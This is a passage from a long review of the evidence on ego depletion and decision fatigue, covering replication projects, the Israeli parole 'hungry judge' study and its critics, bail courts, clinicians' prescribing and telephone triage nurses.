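These are fair reasons not to treat the 2016 project as conclusive, but the complaint about tasks does not explain the result from Vohs and colleagues. They asked specialists in ego depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories then rated how effective each was likely to be. One of the chosen measures was persistence at impossible puzzles, as in the radish experiment. Another pair of tasks might still work better, but supporters would then need to specify in advance which tasks cause depletion and why. Vohs and colleagues note that current theories generally do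 not specify this.

### Stronger and longer tasks

Another reply is that the demanding tasks were too weak or too short to deplete anyone. The experiments below differ in how long people worked before the second task.

| Experiment | Demanding task | Length | People compared | Effect, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and colleagues, writing | Story without "a" or "n" | 5 minutes | 1,245 | 0.01 |
| Vohs and colleagues, letters | Crossing out "e" under complex rules | 8 minutes | 1,216 | 0.12 |

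Difficulty alone does not seem to be enough to impair performance on a later task. Volunteers rated the restricted story as far more demanding than the ordinary one (d = 3.1), while the difference between the two versions of the letter task was much smaller (d = 0.5). Yet the restricted story had no measurable effect on answers to the estimation questions.

*Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) used a longer and harder first stage. Some volunteers spent 21 minutes on memory, task-switching and arithmetic problems, most of which became harder as people improved, while others watched nature films and did easy sums. The demanding tasks raised both reported fatigue (d = 0.90) and blood pressure, a sign of effort, so the manipulation worked. Among volunteers who were not offered a bonus, the two groups then did equally well on a Stroop task, and the data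 were about 4.4 times more probable under no effect than under the alternative tested.

That comparison involved only about 85 people. Its interval includes effects as large as 0.37, so the result is evidence against the medium-sized effect reported in the early literature, but the comparison could easily have missed a smaller one.

The best evidence for the supporters' position is *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Participants did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a go/no-go task, in which they had to respond to most signals but hold back for some. Across 14 samples totalling 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35. It varied no more between samples than expected by chance, and the Bayes factor in favour of an effect was over 700. This effect is about half the 2010 estimate and several times larger than those in the earlier multi-laboratory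 tests.

This result makes it hard to argue that earlier effort never affects later performance, but teams that did not design the method still need to confirm it. The cause is also unclear. Both tasks require people to suppress an automatic response, so the volunteers may have tired of that particular activity without losing a general supply of self-control. Half an hour of repetitive work could also have bored them.

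If depletion builds up, performance should get steadily worse as demanding work continues. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) reports an online test of this prediction. Volunteers alternated between two tasks. One was a Stroop task using numbers, in either a more or a less demanding version, and the other required attention to either a whole figure or its parts. The researchers expected the more demanding Stroop version to harm performance on the other task increasingly over time, but they found no evidence that it did. Because the experiment did not produce ego depletion at all, it provides little evidence about how quickly depletion would grow if it occurred.

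### Conservation instead of exhaustion

Supporters of the theory now put more weight on the idea that people conserve their self-control. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) suggest that people cut back when they are using energy unsustainably fast, but will still use it if the task is important enough, demands are exceptionally high, or they expect to recover soon. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, also emphasises conservation and describes the replicability of ego depletion as "well established".

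That description was too strong in 2024, because the three large projects had already found effects of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.06. The emphasis on conservation also makes failed experiments easier to explain away, because a supporter can say that volunteers who performed normally were depleted but drew on their reserves.

Mlynski and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by measuring effort as well as performance. They offered half of their volunteers up to €4 for correct answers on the Stroop task. If depleted people perform normally by trying harder, those offered money should have shown a larger rise in blood pressure than rested people offered the same money. The rise was 4.0 mmHg in the depleted group and 4.6 in the rested group, a difference well within chance. Without a bonus, the rises were 1.5 and 1.7 respectively. These results also don't support the rival view that depleted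 people become less motivated, because money increased effort in both groups and the depleting task had no detectable effect.

### Consequences for decision fatigue

The failed replications weaken a theory that many field studies cite to explain decision fatigue. A researcher who finds that judges or doctors decide differently late in the day cannot support the finding by citing ego depletion as an established mechanism. The researcher has to use the field data alone to rule out other explanations, such as a change in the kinds of cases that come up later.

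Decision fatigue could exist even if the strength model is wrong, since theories in which people weigh effort against its benefits do not depend on a store of energy. None of the large projects tested decision fatigue directly, because none asked people to make a long series of decisions. Their volunteers crossed out letters, named colours or wrote stories, and usually had nothing at stake in the result.

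The difference in duration matters just as much. An eight-hour shift lasts twelve times as long as the longest first task in these experiments. A small loss after ten minutes might accumulate over a shift, or it might disappear at each pause between cases. The laboratory results do not show which, so an effect of 0.06 cannot be scaled up to predict a reviewer's performance in the eighth hour, or taken as evidence that performance will hold steady.

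## Court records: parole and bail decisions

Judges on parole boards and in bail courts make dozens of decisions a day that affect people's freedom. Their records contain long series of decisions with real stakes, which the ego-depletion experiments lacked. But researchers cannot control the order of cases, so rulings may change during a session because the cases differ rather than because the judge is tired. The dispute over the best-known court study is mostly about this problem.

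### The Israeli parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced Israeli judges made on 50 days. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge decided about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a late-morning snack and lunch.

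At the start of a session, judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners. By the end the rate had fallen to nearly zero, and after the break it returned to about 65%. All eight judges were more likely to favour prisoners at the start than at the end. However, the lowest rates come from the few sessions that ran long. Over the first 80% of cases in each session, the rate fell by about 45 percentage points.

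Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then defaulted to leaving the prisoner where he was. They counted postponements as refusals because these also left the prisoner in place, and postponements made up almost half of all refusals. Refusing also seemed to take less work. Favourable rulings averaged 7.4 minutes and 90 words in the written verdict, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones.

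When the study's researchers included both the number of cases and the minutes worked in one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This is weak evidence for decision fatigue in the strict sense, meaning tiredness from making decisions rather than from hours worked, because the two measures were closely correlated (0.72). The researchers did not measure the judges' mental state, and because every break included food, they could not separate the effect of eating from that of rest. The popular name for the result, the "hungry judge effect", therefore implies more than the researchers concluded.

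Nobody in the courtroom seems to have noticed the pattern. The researchers showed 16 parole board members three descriptions of how rulings might vary with case order. Fifteen said that order made no difference, one chose a rising trend, and none chose the description that matched the data.

Some critics consider the effect too large to be psychological. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) converted a fall from 65% to 5% into a Cohen's d of 1.96, about thirty times the average effect in the large ego-depletion replications. The psychologist Daniel Lakens compared an effect of this size to the difference in height between Dutch men and women, and argued that if hunger affected people this much, society would have noticed and organised itself around it. The size does not rule out an effect of fatigue, but it makes it likely that something else produced a good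 part of the curve.

### The order of the cases

If weaker cases tend to come later, case-ordering bias will make the success rate fall during a session even if the judge never tires. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell University, suspected this bias as soon as the study appeared. He told Scientific American (*Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, 2011) that the judges might have chosen the order of their cases without the researchers realising it. Jonathan Levav, one of the researchers, replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

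Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, gathered data on another 227 decisions and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and other people involved. They found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. According to their figures, quoted in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022), about a third of prisoners had no lawyer, and 15% of them succeeded, compared with 35% of those who had one.

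Suppose every prisoner with a lawyer went first. The success rate would then drop from 35% to 15% during the session, even if the judge treated every case alike. This 20-point drop is much smaller than the one in the parole study, but it would be steeper if lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected.

Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to their analysis. They also denied that prison of origin determined the order, although they had this information for only five of the 50 days. Glöckner and Chatziathanasiou both point out that Danziger and colleagues did not report whether the effect had become smaller. In the original paper, they had said that a case's place in the order depended almost entirely on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived,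 which does not explain how prisoners without lawyers got their places.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two of the original authors, analysed new records from the same setting, covering 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of successful requests fell from about 60% to about 30% during a session. After allowing for the offence, sentence length, legal representation and other factors, they estimated that each later place in the session reduced a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

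Of twelve case characteristics checked, only legal representation varied with case order. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later ones, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two suggests that lawyers account for about 3 percentage points of the difference in parole rates between early and later cases. In these data, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners without lawyers tended to appear later, but this explains only a small part of the decline in parole rates.

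The new decline is much smaller than the original one and is a better guide to the size of the effect. It is not an independent confirmation, because the records come from the same parole system and two of the original researchers took part. The paper is also a discussion paper and may still change. An unrecorded feature of the cases, such as other charges pending against a prisoner, could also have varied with their order.

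### A judge who plans around lunch

Even a random order of cases could produce a falling curve if the judge chooses when to stop. Glöckner demonstrated this by simulating a judge who never tires and makes no errors. The simulation works as follows:

1. The computer creates 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favourable ruling, the same share as in the parole study.
2. It gives each case a length. Favourable cases last 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, again as in the study, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.
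3. The judge works through the cases until the next one would take the session past 60 minutes.
4. The judge then takes a break, and the case that did not fit becomes the first case of the next session.

The judge needs only a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. As the break approaches, more of the long cases have to wait until after it, and long cases more often end in favourable rulings. The table uses Glöckner's figures to show how this affects the next case.

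| Minutes left in the session | Favourable cases short enough to start | Unfavourable cases short enough to start | Share of startable cases that are favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 8 | 62% | 92% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The postponed cases also raise the success rate at the start of the next session. The simulated curve therefore starts high, drops towards zero and recovers after each break, even though the simulation includes no fatigue.

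Danziger and colleagues had reported that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, so Glöckner also simulated a judge who cannot estimate their length and stops once the time limit has passed. In this simulation, the analysis itself can create a decline in the success rate. The case that runs past the limit is more likely to be a long, favourable one. Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5% of cases in each session to avoid very small samples, which removes a disproportionate number of favourable rulings from the end. With a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other, the simulated success rate fell by about 15 points.

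Glöckner acknowledges that his explanation is incomplete. He estimates that it accounts for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points. His simulated sessions began with a success rate of about 45%, well below the real 65%. The high rate first thing in the morning is especially hard to explain, because a judge is unlikely to have postponed those cases from the day before.

Meier and colleagues used their newer records to test Glöckner's explanation that judges put off long cases until after a break. If so, the cases that open a session should take longer than those that end it, but they found no clear difference. They then left out the first three cases in each session, and separately the last three. The decline became smaller each time but did not disappear, whereas Glöckner's account implies that it should have nearly vanished. They also kept the last 5% of cases, so leaving those out cannot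 have caused the decline. Planning around breaks may well have made the original curve steeper, but it probably does not explain the newer one.

### Whether granting parole tires a judge more

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, assumed for the sake of argument that the order of cases was random and asked whether the original data fit the explanation that Danziger and colleagues had proposed. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge should be more tired after granting a request than after refusing one, and so less likely to grant the next.

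The data showed the opposite. In their model, each case already heard in a session multiplied the odds of parole by about 0.66, and each parole already granted multiplied them by about 1.43. The odds for the next prisoner therefore fell by about a third after a refusal, but by only about 6% after a grant, when the two effects almost cancelled out.

This result could be misleading if some judges tire faster than others. A judge who tires slowly will have granted many requests by mid-session and will still be granting them, which makes past grants seem to encourage new ones. Daljord and colleagues therefore estimated the pattern separately for each judge. Past grants were still associated with more new grants for five of the eight judges, clearly so for two. Only one judge showed all three signs that the theory predicts: a decline in grants during sessions, a recovery after breaks, and fewer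 new grants after past grants. Most of the individual results are uncertain because there were so few rulings per judge.

Meier and colleagues found the same tendency in their newer data. They replied that Daljord and colleagues had tested one particular theory and could not rule out hunger, low mood or a more general tiredness. Daljord and colleagues largely agree, but add that a broad theory of fatigue is hard to test because it could explain a rising success rate as easily as a falling one. Their result is also compatible with case-ordering bias. If one lawyer's strong cases come one after another, favourable rulings will cluster whatever state the judge is in.

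### Bail decisions in a busy American court

A court with fixed breaks and many more cases provides a better test. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, studied 96,318 decisions by 41 judges in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. After an arrest, a judge either released the defendant unconditionally until the next hearing or imposed a restriction, usually bail. Few defendants could pay bail on the spot, so defendants given bail usually went to jail. The court generally heard defendants in order of arrest and scheduled lunch and dinner for set times, so judges had much less opportunity to plan their breaks around particular cases.

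Shroff and Vamvourellis attribute most of an early fall in the release rate to changes in the mix of cases. The unadjusted rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, which resembles an effect of fatigue, but the share of serious charges and the kinds of defence lawyer also changed during the day. The researchers used records of each defendant's history, charge, lawyer and judge to estimate what the release rate would have been at each hour if the mix of cases had stayed the same.

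A decline of about 6 percentage points remained between 10 a.m. and the lunch break, and another of about 6 points between 6 p.m. and the dinner break. The release rate was stable in the sessions after lunch and after dinner, when judges had been working longest. A meal also made no clear difference, though a recovery as large as the one in the parole study would have been obvious. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points lower to 3 points higher.

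These results do not rule out fatigue. If later defendants were better candidates for release in ways the court did not record, that could have hidden a decline. Shroff and Vamvourellis consider this implausible because the difference would have had to offset fatigue almost exactly in two separate sessions. They also cite evidence that judges setting bail often rely on a single piece of information instead of weighing the whole case, so these decisions may be too easy to tire a judge.

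Findings from other court studies are inconsistent. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges by Plonsky and colleagues (2019), in which applicants heard earlier in the day were less likely to succeed, the reverse of the parole result. Those judges decided at most five cases a day, so fatigue had little chance to build up. Chatziathanasiou describes two claims about tired or uncomfortable judges that weakened when the legal scholar Holger Spamann re-examined them. One was that judges give longer sentences after losing an hour's sleep when the clocks change. The effect disappeared when Spamann included cases that ended without a prison sentence. The other was that immigration judges are harsher on hot days, a result Spamann could not reproduce with a larger sample.

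### When the judge has a recommendation to review

Bail judges often hear a recommendation from the prosecutor before they decide, which makes their work more like reviewing a machine's advice. If agreeing is easier than disagreeing, decision fatigue should make judges depart from recommendations less often as a session goes on.

Torres and Williams (2022) looked for decision fatigue in 284 New Jersey bail cases. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis, Torres and Williams found some evidence that it affected bail amounts and how much judges engaged with defendants, but no evidence that it affected how often judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations.

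A researcher could easily miss a moderate effect in a sample of this size. Suppose judges depart from half of all recommendations. With 142 early cases and 142 late ones, the departure rate would have to change by about 17 percentage points for the researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The larger study by Shroff and Vamvourellis, which included the prosecutor's request in 39,157 cases, makes the result more convincing. Judges agreed to 99% of requests for unconditional release but only 57% of requests for bail. The rate of agreement barely changed during a session. It was 2.7 percentage points lower in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before, as would be expected from fatigue, but the difference was well within chance.

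Agreeing with the prosecutor may not be a judge's default. These judges refused more than 40% of bail requests, and when they did set bail, they seldom chose the amount the prosecutor had requested. Prosecutors may also get tired and change what they request. Shroff and Vamvourellis mention both problems. They also repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of agreement, which required the judge's amount to be within $1,000 of the prosecutor's, and the result was almost the same.

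A steady rate of agreement also does not prove that scrutiny stayed the same. Suppose a judge refuses 43 of every 100 requests to set bail, in both the morning and the afternoon. Without bail, 35 of the 43 defendants from the morning refusals would return to court, but only 25 of the 43 from the afternoon would. The judge agrees with 57% of requests in both periods but has become worse at telling which to refuse. The New Jersey finding that judges engaged less with defendants would fit such a decline, since a judge who asks fewer questions could still depart from recommendations as often as before. Neither study measured whether the departures were correct.

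A prosecutor also represents one side, and a defence lawyer is there to argue for the other. This gives judges a reason to question the prosecutor, which reviewers of software often lack. The Israeli parole judges also reviewed proposals on which the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed. They saw about five a day and approved every one. Danziger and colleagues left these out of the analysis because they did not consider them real decisions. If reviewers approve everything all day, their approval rate cannot show whether their scrutiny declined.

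### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

Advocates of AI in courts often cite the parole study. Chatziathanasiou found it cited in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces, usually in response to concerns that software such as COMPAS, which gives judges an estimate of a defendant's risk, may be biased. The argument is that even a biased algorithm could hardly be worse than a judge whose parole decisions depend on how close it is to lunch.

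Chatziathanasiou objects that this makes courts look so arbitrary that almost any software seems better, which discourages people from weighing the biases it could introduce. He also warns that exaggerating the courts' failings damages public trust in them. He accepts that human bias can be a good reason to use decision aids, but not that this study is good evidence of it. His conclusion that there is no hungry judge effect now looks too strong, because Meier and colleagues have since found a smaller decline that survives several of the objections. But his criticism of the argument does not depend on the effect being zero.

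Even if fatigue does affect judges, software like COMPAS may not solve the problem, because it only advises them. A tired judge still has to decide whether to follow the software's assessment, and accepting it may be the easiest option. Chatziathanasiou notes that judges may trust such assessments too much, and that warnings about the software's limits have had very little effect.

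## Clinical records: prescribing, surgery and telephone triage

Clinics and telephone helplines record far more decisions than parole boards do, and some assign patients to staff in an order nobody chooses. Several studies of these records have found that doctors and nurses prescribe, operate or refer differently the longer they have been working, but the most carefully controlled study, of Swedish telephone nurses, found no clear difference.

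### Antibiotics late in the session

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, so antibiotics do not help with them. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics may have to explain this to a disappointed patient, so writing the prescription is often easier. If decision fatigue makes doctors choose the easier option, antibiotic prescribing should rise as a clinic session goes on.

Linder and colleagues (2014) examined how antibiotic prescribing changed over clinic sessions, using 21,867 visits for respiratory infections to 23 primary care practices in Boston. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they used national guidelines to separate infections that sometimes need antibiotics from those that never do. About two-thirds of the visits were for infections that never need them. Compared with the first hour of a session, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were about the same in the second hour,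 14% higher in the third and 26% higher in the fourth.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A large change in the odds can mean a modest change in the number of patients affected. Fox News reported that doctors prescribed antibiotics for infections that never need them about 30% of the time at 1 p.m. and close to 35% at 4 p.m. A rate of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43, and raising those odds by 26% gives 0.54, which corresponds to a rate of 35%. About five more patients in every hundred therefore received a drug that the guidelines advised against at 4 p.m. than at 1 p.m.

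Time-of-day confounding could explain some of this rise because patients may differ from hour to hour, as with case-ordering bias in the courts. People who feel worse may ask for a same-day appointment and get one of the last slots. Prescribing rose during both the morning and afternoon sessions, which counts against a steady change in patients over the whole day, but sicker people could still have taken the late slots in both sessions.

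The size of the effect also depends on how researchers divide the session. Patient Care describes another analysis by Linder's group, which compared the last hour of each session with all the earlier hours. When the diagnosis did not justify antibiotics, doctors prescribed them in 50.6% of visits in the last hour and 47.6% of earlier visits, a difference of only three percentage points.

### Orthopaedic surgeons

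Persson and colleagues (2019) studied 848 appointments with Swedish orthopaedic surgeons over 133 shifts. In an interview, *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, they explain that the order of appointments should not have depended on the type or severity of a patient's problem. The surgeons also had no financial reason to favour or avoid surgery.

The odds that the surgeon would schedule an operation fell by 10.5% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 16%) with each further appointment, according to the abstract quoted by Healthcare Economist. At that rate, a surgeon who schedules operations for 40% of first patients would do so for about 28% of sixth patients and 20% of tenth patients. The average shift had a little over six appointments.

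The order of patients makes this a better test than the antibiotic study, but fatigue is not the only possible cause. Surgeons who are running late may avoid arranging operations to save time. Linköping University (2019) concluded in its announcement that surgeons tend to "avoid big decisions" late in the day. A lower rate of operations fits this, but it does not show whether the later decisions were worse.

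### Scottish helpline nurses

Nurses on a telephone helpline cannot choose the order of their callers. Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied 150 nurses at NHS 24, the Scottish helpline, over two shifts each. The nurses asked about symptoms and decided where to send the caller and how urgently. The researchers counted an urgent referral to another health professional within 12 hours as the conservative choice. That choice is safe for the patient and easier for the nurse, who can pass on the responsibility and any remaining uncertainty.

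The main analysis covered 3,948 calls, of which 78% ended in a conservative decision. Allan and colleagues planned four tests, which counted either calls or hours, from either the last break or the start of the shift. All four adjusted for the hour of the day. The odds of a conservative decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break (95% interval 2.2% to 8.8%) and by 20.5% with each hour since the last break (9.1% to 33.2%). Over the average 2.1 hours between breaks, the estimated share of conservative decisions rose from 75.4% to 82.0%.

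Neither the number of calls nor the hours worked since the start of the shift made a clear difference. If this result is right, fatigue builds up between breaks, and a rest of about 25 minutes, the median in this study, largely removes it. Calls and time since the last break both predicted the change, so the data do not show whether making decisions or simply being at work caused it. Allan and colleagues also did not know what callers had said, so they could not judge whether the extra referrals were unnecessary.

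### Family doctors, hospital doctors and army doctors

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, tested whether Australian family doctors' prescribing changed as the day went on. They expected more prescriptions for antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (drugs for anxiety and insomnia), because patients often want these immediately. They expected fewer for statins, which lower cholesterol, and for osteoporosis drugs, because the doctor has to think of these and persuade the patient to take them.

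The analysis covered 262,456 consultations with 2,909 doctors. Over 15 consultations, about an average day's work, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 21.9% for statins and 25.0% for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescribing did not change, and benzodiazepine prescribing fell slightly. Records from an earlier period showed the same pattern, except for the fall in benzodiazepine prescribing. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in about 12% of consultations, so an 8.7% rise in the odds means about one more prescription per 100 consultations.

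Prescriptions rose for some drugs and fell for others, which a general tendency to prescribe more or less cannot explain. A change in patients' reasons for visiting could explain it. If more people come with infections later in the day and fewer for long-term conditions, antibiotic prescriptions will rise and statin prescriptions will fall even if the doctors never tire. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for their reason for visiting. The rise in antibiotic prescribing was also steepest between the first five consultations and the next five, which is early for fatigue to set in.

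Two later studies give the idea little support. *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) followed 43 American hospital doctors through 1,306 working days. It looked for events that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that work against each other or giving a possibly unnecessary blood transfusion. The odds of at least one event in a day barely changed with each consecutive day worked (up 2%, with an interval from 4.5% lower to 9% higher). This result is little evidence about fatigue within a shift, because the doctors went home between days.

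The same odds rose by 10.7% with each additional patient that day. Kruer and colleagues consider this a sign that heavy workloads threaten the quality of care, but each extra patient is also another chance for something to go wrong. At least one event occurred on 23% of days, and a typical day had 13 patients. If every patient carried the same small risk, a fourteenth would raise the odds of an event by about 9% even if care did not get worse.

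*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about two million consultations in the Israeli army. Doctors gave sick leave in 12.4% of consultations at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% at 8 a.m. to 3.0% at noon, fell to 2.4% after lunch and returned to 3.0% by 4 p.m. Antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain showed no consistent trend.

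The recovery after lunch resembles the effect of a break, but it could also reflect differences between patients. The clinics saw fewer patients during the lunch hour, and those who came then may have been the ones who could not wait. Soldiers who wake up ill probably also come early, which would explain the sick leave. Gutman and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, but they did not adjust for differences between patients when they compared hours.

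### Choosing what counts as fatigue

These studies use different signs of fatigue and different measures of the work that causes it.

| Study | Work that accumulates | Choice treated as easier | Change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linder and colleagues | Hours into the session | Prescribing antibiotics | More prescriptions |
| Persson and colleagues | Appointments in the shift | Not operating | Fewer operations |
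| Allan and colleagues | Calls or hours since a break | Referring the caller urgently | More referrals |
| Maier and colleagues | Consultations in the day | Depends on the drug | As predicted for three of five drugs |
| Gutman and colleagues | Hour of the day | Refusing sick leave; referring to emergency care | Less sick leave, more referrals |

Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the choices are hard to reconcile. Fatigue supposedly leads civilian doctors to give patients the antibiotics they want, but leads army doctors to refuse patients the sick leave they want. If sick leave had risen during the day, researchers could have explained that as fatigue too, since granting a request avoids an argument. Maier and colleagues suggested that strict regulation might have made prescribing opioids the exception in Australia instead of the default. They may be right, but they proposed this only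 after finding that prescribing did not rise as predicted.

Andersson and colleagues consider the main weakness of the literature to be that researchers can choose the outcome, the measure of work, the cut-off points and the direction that counts as fatigue. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

The literature as a whole is divided. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests, 45% found a significant effect. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so clinicians' decisions probably do change over time in many settings. But the count does not show how large the changes are or whether fatigue causes them. The other 55% of tests do not rule out an effect, because some may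 have been too small to detect one. The review also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently.

### The Swedish registered report

Persson and Gustav Tinghög, who had both worked on the surgery study, later joined Andersson in a study designed to avoid both confounding and flexible analysis. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data, so they could not try several analyses and choose the one with the most interesting result.

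The researchers worked with 1177, the Swedish national telephone service, where nurses rate each caller's need for care on five levels from "wait" to "immediately". They first explored 203,100 earlier judgements to find fair comparisons and wrote exact rules for selecting calls. After the journal accepted the plan in May 2024, they obtained 231,076 new calls handled by 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

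In the new data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about 8 a.m., 19.3% at about 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. The callers also change over the day, partly because ordinary clinics close in the evening, so this rise is not clear evidence of decision fatigue. For this reason, Andersson and colleagues had decided in advance not to use time of day as a measure of fatigue.

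Their first comparison used the hours between 1 and 5 p.m., when morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for those on the afternoon shift. Both groups answered calls from the same pool of callers, and the service passed each call to a nurse in roughly the order in which it arrived. Assignment was therefore quasi-random, meaning that the service did not formally randomize calls but nothing about a caller influenced whether a tired or a fresh nurse answered. The same nurses worked both kinds of shift, so the groups did not consist of different types of nurse.

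The second comparison was between calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. Andersson and colleagues included a break only if the nurse had taken at least five calls on each side of it, with no more than five minutes between calls.

In both comparisons, the researchers tested two predictions they had derived from rational inattention: tired nurses should give higher urgency ratings and choose their personal default more often. They defined the default separately for each type of complaint, so a nurse could have one usual rating for chest pain and another for a rash. The study was large enough to detect an effect about half the size of the one Persson and colleagues had reported for surgeons, equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.20 or a 50% increase in the odds.

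| Comparison and outcome | Calls | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts, urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 |
| Overlapping shifts, default | 6,158 | odds × 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| Around breaks, urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |
| Around breaks, default | 2,779 | odds × 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |

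All four Bayes factors favoured no effect, so under the plan's rules the study found no support for decision fatigue. None of the intervals includes an effect as large as the target. Around breaks, the estimates were opposite to the expected direction: nurses assigned slightly lower urgency and used defaults less when they should have been more tired. Exploratory tests of call length and of how often nurses consulted someone else also found little or no effect.

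Under the strict selection, the largest of the four tests includes only about 4% of the 231,076 calls, so each test's precision depends on fewer than 10,000 calls. The selection was sensible, because the discarded calls could not be used to separate fatigue from changes in the callers.

### How strong the evidence for no effect is

The Bayes factors make the evidence for "no effect" look stronger than it is. Calculating one requires a prior, which specifies how large an effect the alternative to "no effect" allows. Andersson and colleagues used a very wide prior, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. Two averages on a scale from 0 to 4 cannot differ by more than 4 points, yet more than two-thirds of this prior covers larger differences. An alternative that puts most of its probability on impossible differences will fit almost any data badly, which makes "no effect" look good by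 comparison.

A narrower prior allows a fairer comparison between fatigue and no effect. If its standard deviation equals the effect that the study was designed to detect, recalculating from the published estimates and standard errors gives Bayes factors around breaks of about 14 for urgency and 10 for defaults, which is still fairly strong evidence for no effect. At the shift overlap, the Bayes factors drop to about 2.4 for defaults and 0.7 for urgency, and the urgency result very slightly favours fatigue. Under the study's own rules, these four numbers would have made the overall verdict "inconclusive".

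The intervals depend much less on the prior and are a better guide. After six hours of work, nurses' urgency ratings could be higher by up to 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.15 points on the five-level scale. Almost all of that interval lies in the direction expected from decision fatigue. The study is therefore good evidence against the large effects reported for surgeons and judges, but it does not rule out a small one. Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain settings, may exist.

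The study also did not measure whether the nurses' decisions were correct. As with the bail judges, accuracy could decline while the average stayed steady, because a tired nurse might send as many callers to a doctor as a fresh one but miss more of those who needed help. More frequent use of the default might reveal some of this decline, but a nurse who makes careless errors in both directions would not necessarily use it more often.

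The nurses' decision support system may also have protected them. It guides them through questions for each symptom, which could keep their assessments thorough even when they are tired. Andersson and colleagues could not see how the nurses used it, and they had no direct measure of how tired the nurses felt.

### Why the Scottish and Swedish results differ

The nurses in Scotland and Sweden did similar work, and software guided both groups, but the researchers compared different calls and measured different outcomes.

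| | Scotland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Urgent referral within 12 hours, yes or no | Five-level urgency rating; use of personal default |
| Definition of a break | Any gap of 15 minutes or more between calls | A gap of 8 to 40 minutes between two busy runs of calls |
| Control for time of day | Statistical adjustment for each hour | Nurses working at the same time; calls close to the same break |
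| More time since the start of the shift | No clear change | No clear change |
| More time since a break | More referrals | No increase |

Neither study found a clear change with total time at work, so their results conflict only about breaks. The Swedish shift comparison cannot settle that conflict because most of the morning nurses would already have had lunch after 6.5 hours. If a break removes fatigue, they may have been about as fresh as their colleagues who had just arrived.

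The Scottish result around breaks may partly reflect how busy the service was. When demand was high, NHS 24 answered urgent calls first and queued less urgent callers for a nurse to ring back. Allan and colleagues left out these return calls because the nurses already knew that they were unlikely to be urgent. The remaining calls from busy periods were therefore more serious on average. Nurses are also least likely to get a 15-minute gap during busy periods, so even a nurse who never tired would seem to refer more callers the longer they had gone without a break. Adjusting for the hour accounts for busy times that recur every day, but not for the difference between a busy evening and a quiet one.

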